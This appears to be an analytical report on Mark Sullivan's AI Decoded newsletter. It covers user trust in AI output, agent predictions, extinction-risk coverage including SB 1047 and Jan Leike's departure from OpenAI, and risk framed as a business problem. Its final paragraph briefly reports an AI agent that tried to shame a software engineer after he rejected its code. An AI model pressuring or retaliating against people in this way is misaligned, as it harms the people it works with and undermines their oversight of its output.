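A careful user would behave this way, but many users don't seem to be careful. In a KPMG survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, which Sullivan himself cites, only 46% trusted the output of AI tools, yet two-thirds sometimes relied on it without checking its accuracy. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least a fifth of respondents don't trust the output but sometimes use it unchecked. Low trust therefore seems to slow people down less than Sullivan supposed.

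He also predicted that 2026 would not be the "year of the agent" and that AI tools would need a decade to prove themselves. He was too cautious about usage, because people outside software development took up agents quickly. But Epoch AI's tests of much newer models support Sullivan's doubt that agents could handle complex and ambiguous work as human experts do.

The article advises companies to give AI the tasks it is good at and to monitor the results. It also quotes Navrina Singh, chief executive of Credo AI, on the value of AI governance. Her company sells an AI governance platform, so she has a financial interest in the subject.

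### Extinction risk

It is unclear what AI Decoded has published about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Searches for issues from 2023 to 2025 on that risk, the safety staff who left OpenAI, and California's SB 1047 found no text by Sullivan, but they did not cover every site that reprints his work.

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have been an obvious subject for a newsletter read by business people. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill would have created safeguards against the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or to develop chemical, nuclear or biological weapons.

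Fast Company covered extinction risk elsewhere, in Chris Morris's article *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring 'safety culture'*. Morris reported on Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike said on leaving that safety had come second to "shiny products". Morris also included estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity: 10% within 20 years from Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Yoshua Bengio, and 10% to 90% from Leike. These are personal guesses, as the width of Leike's range suggests, and the article is not evidence of Sullivan's view.

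### Risk as a business problem

In the openly available texts, Sullivan usually presents a danger in terms of what a company or its leader could lose, such as Anthropic's contract, Altman's reputation or a chatbot operator's money in court. Even the summary of his March article on OpenAI's delayed "adult mode" focuses on how much depends on the company's ability to tell older users from younger ones. This makes the risks concrete for readers who sign contracts and buy software.

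The newsletter is less useful for understanding what could happen to everyone else. The open paragraphs of the February issue mention Americans' constitutional rights and the military's need to compete, but not the civilians an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake. Danger to the public is clearest in the New York article, where users who take bad advice are at risk, and in a January headline about scammers and face-swapping video.

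On 13 February Sullivan covered an AI agent that had tried to shame a software engineer after he rejected its code. The story is closer to safety researchers' worry that AI systems will act against people on their own initiative.
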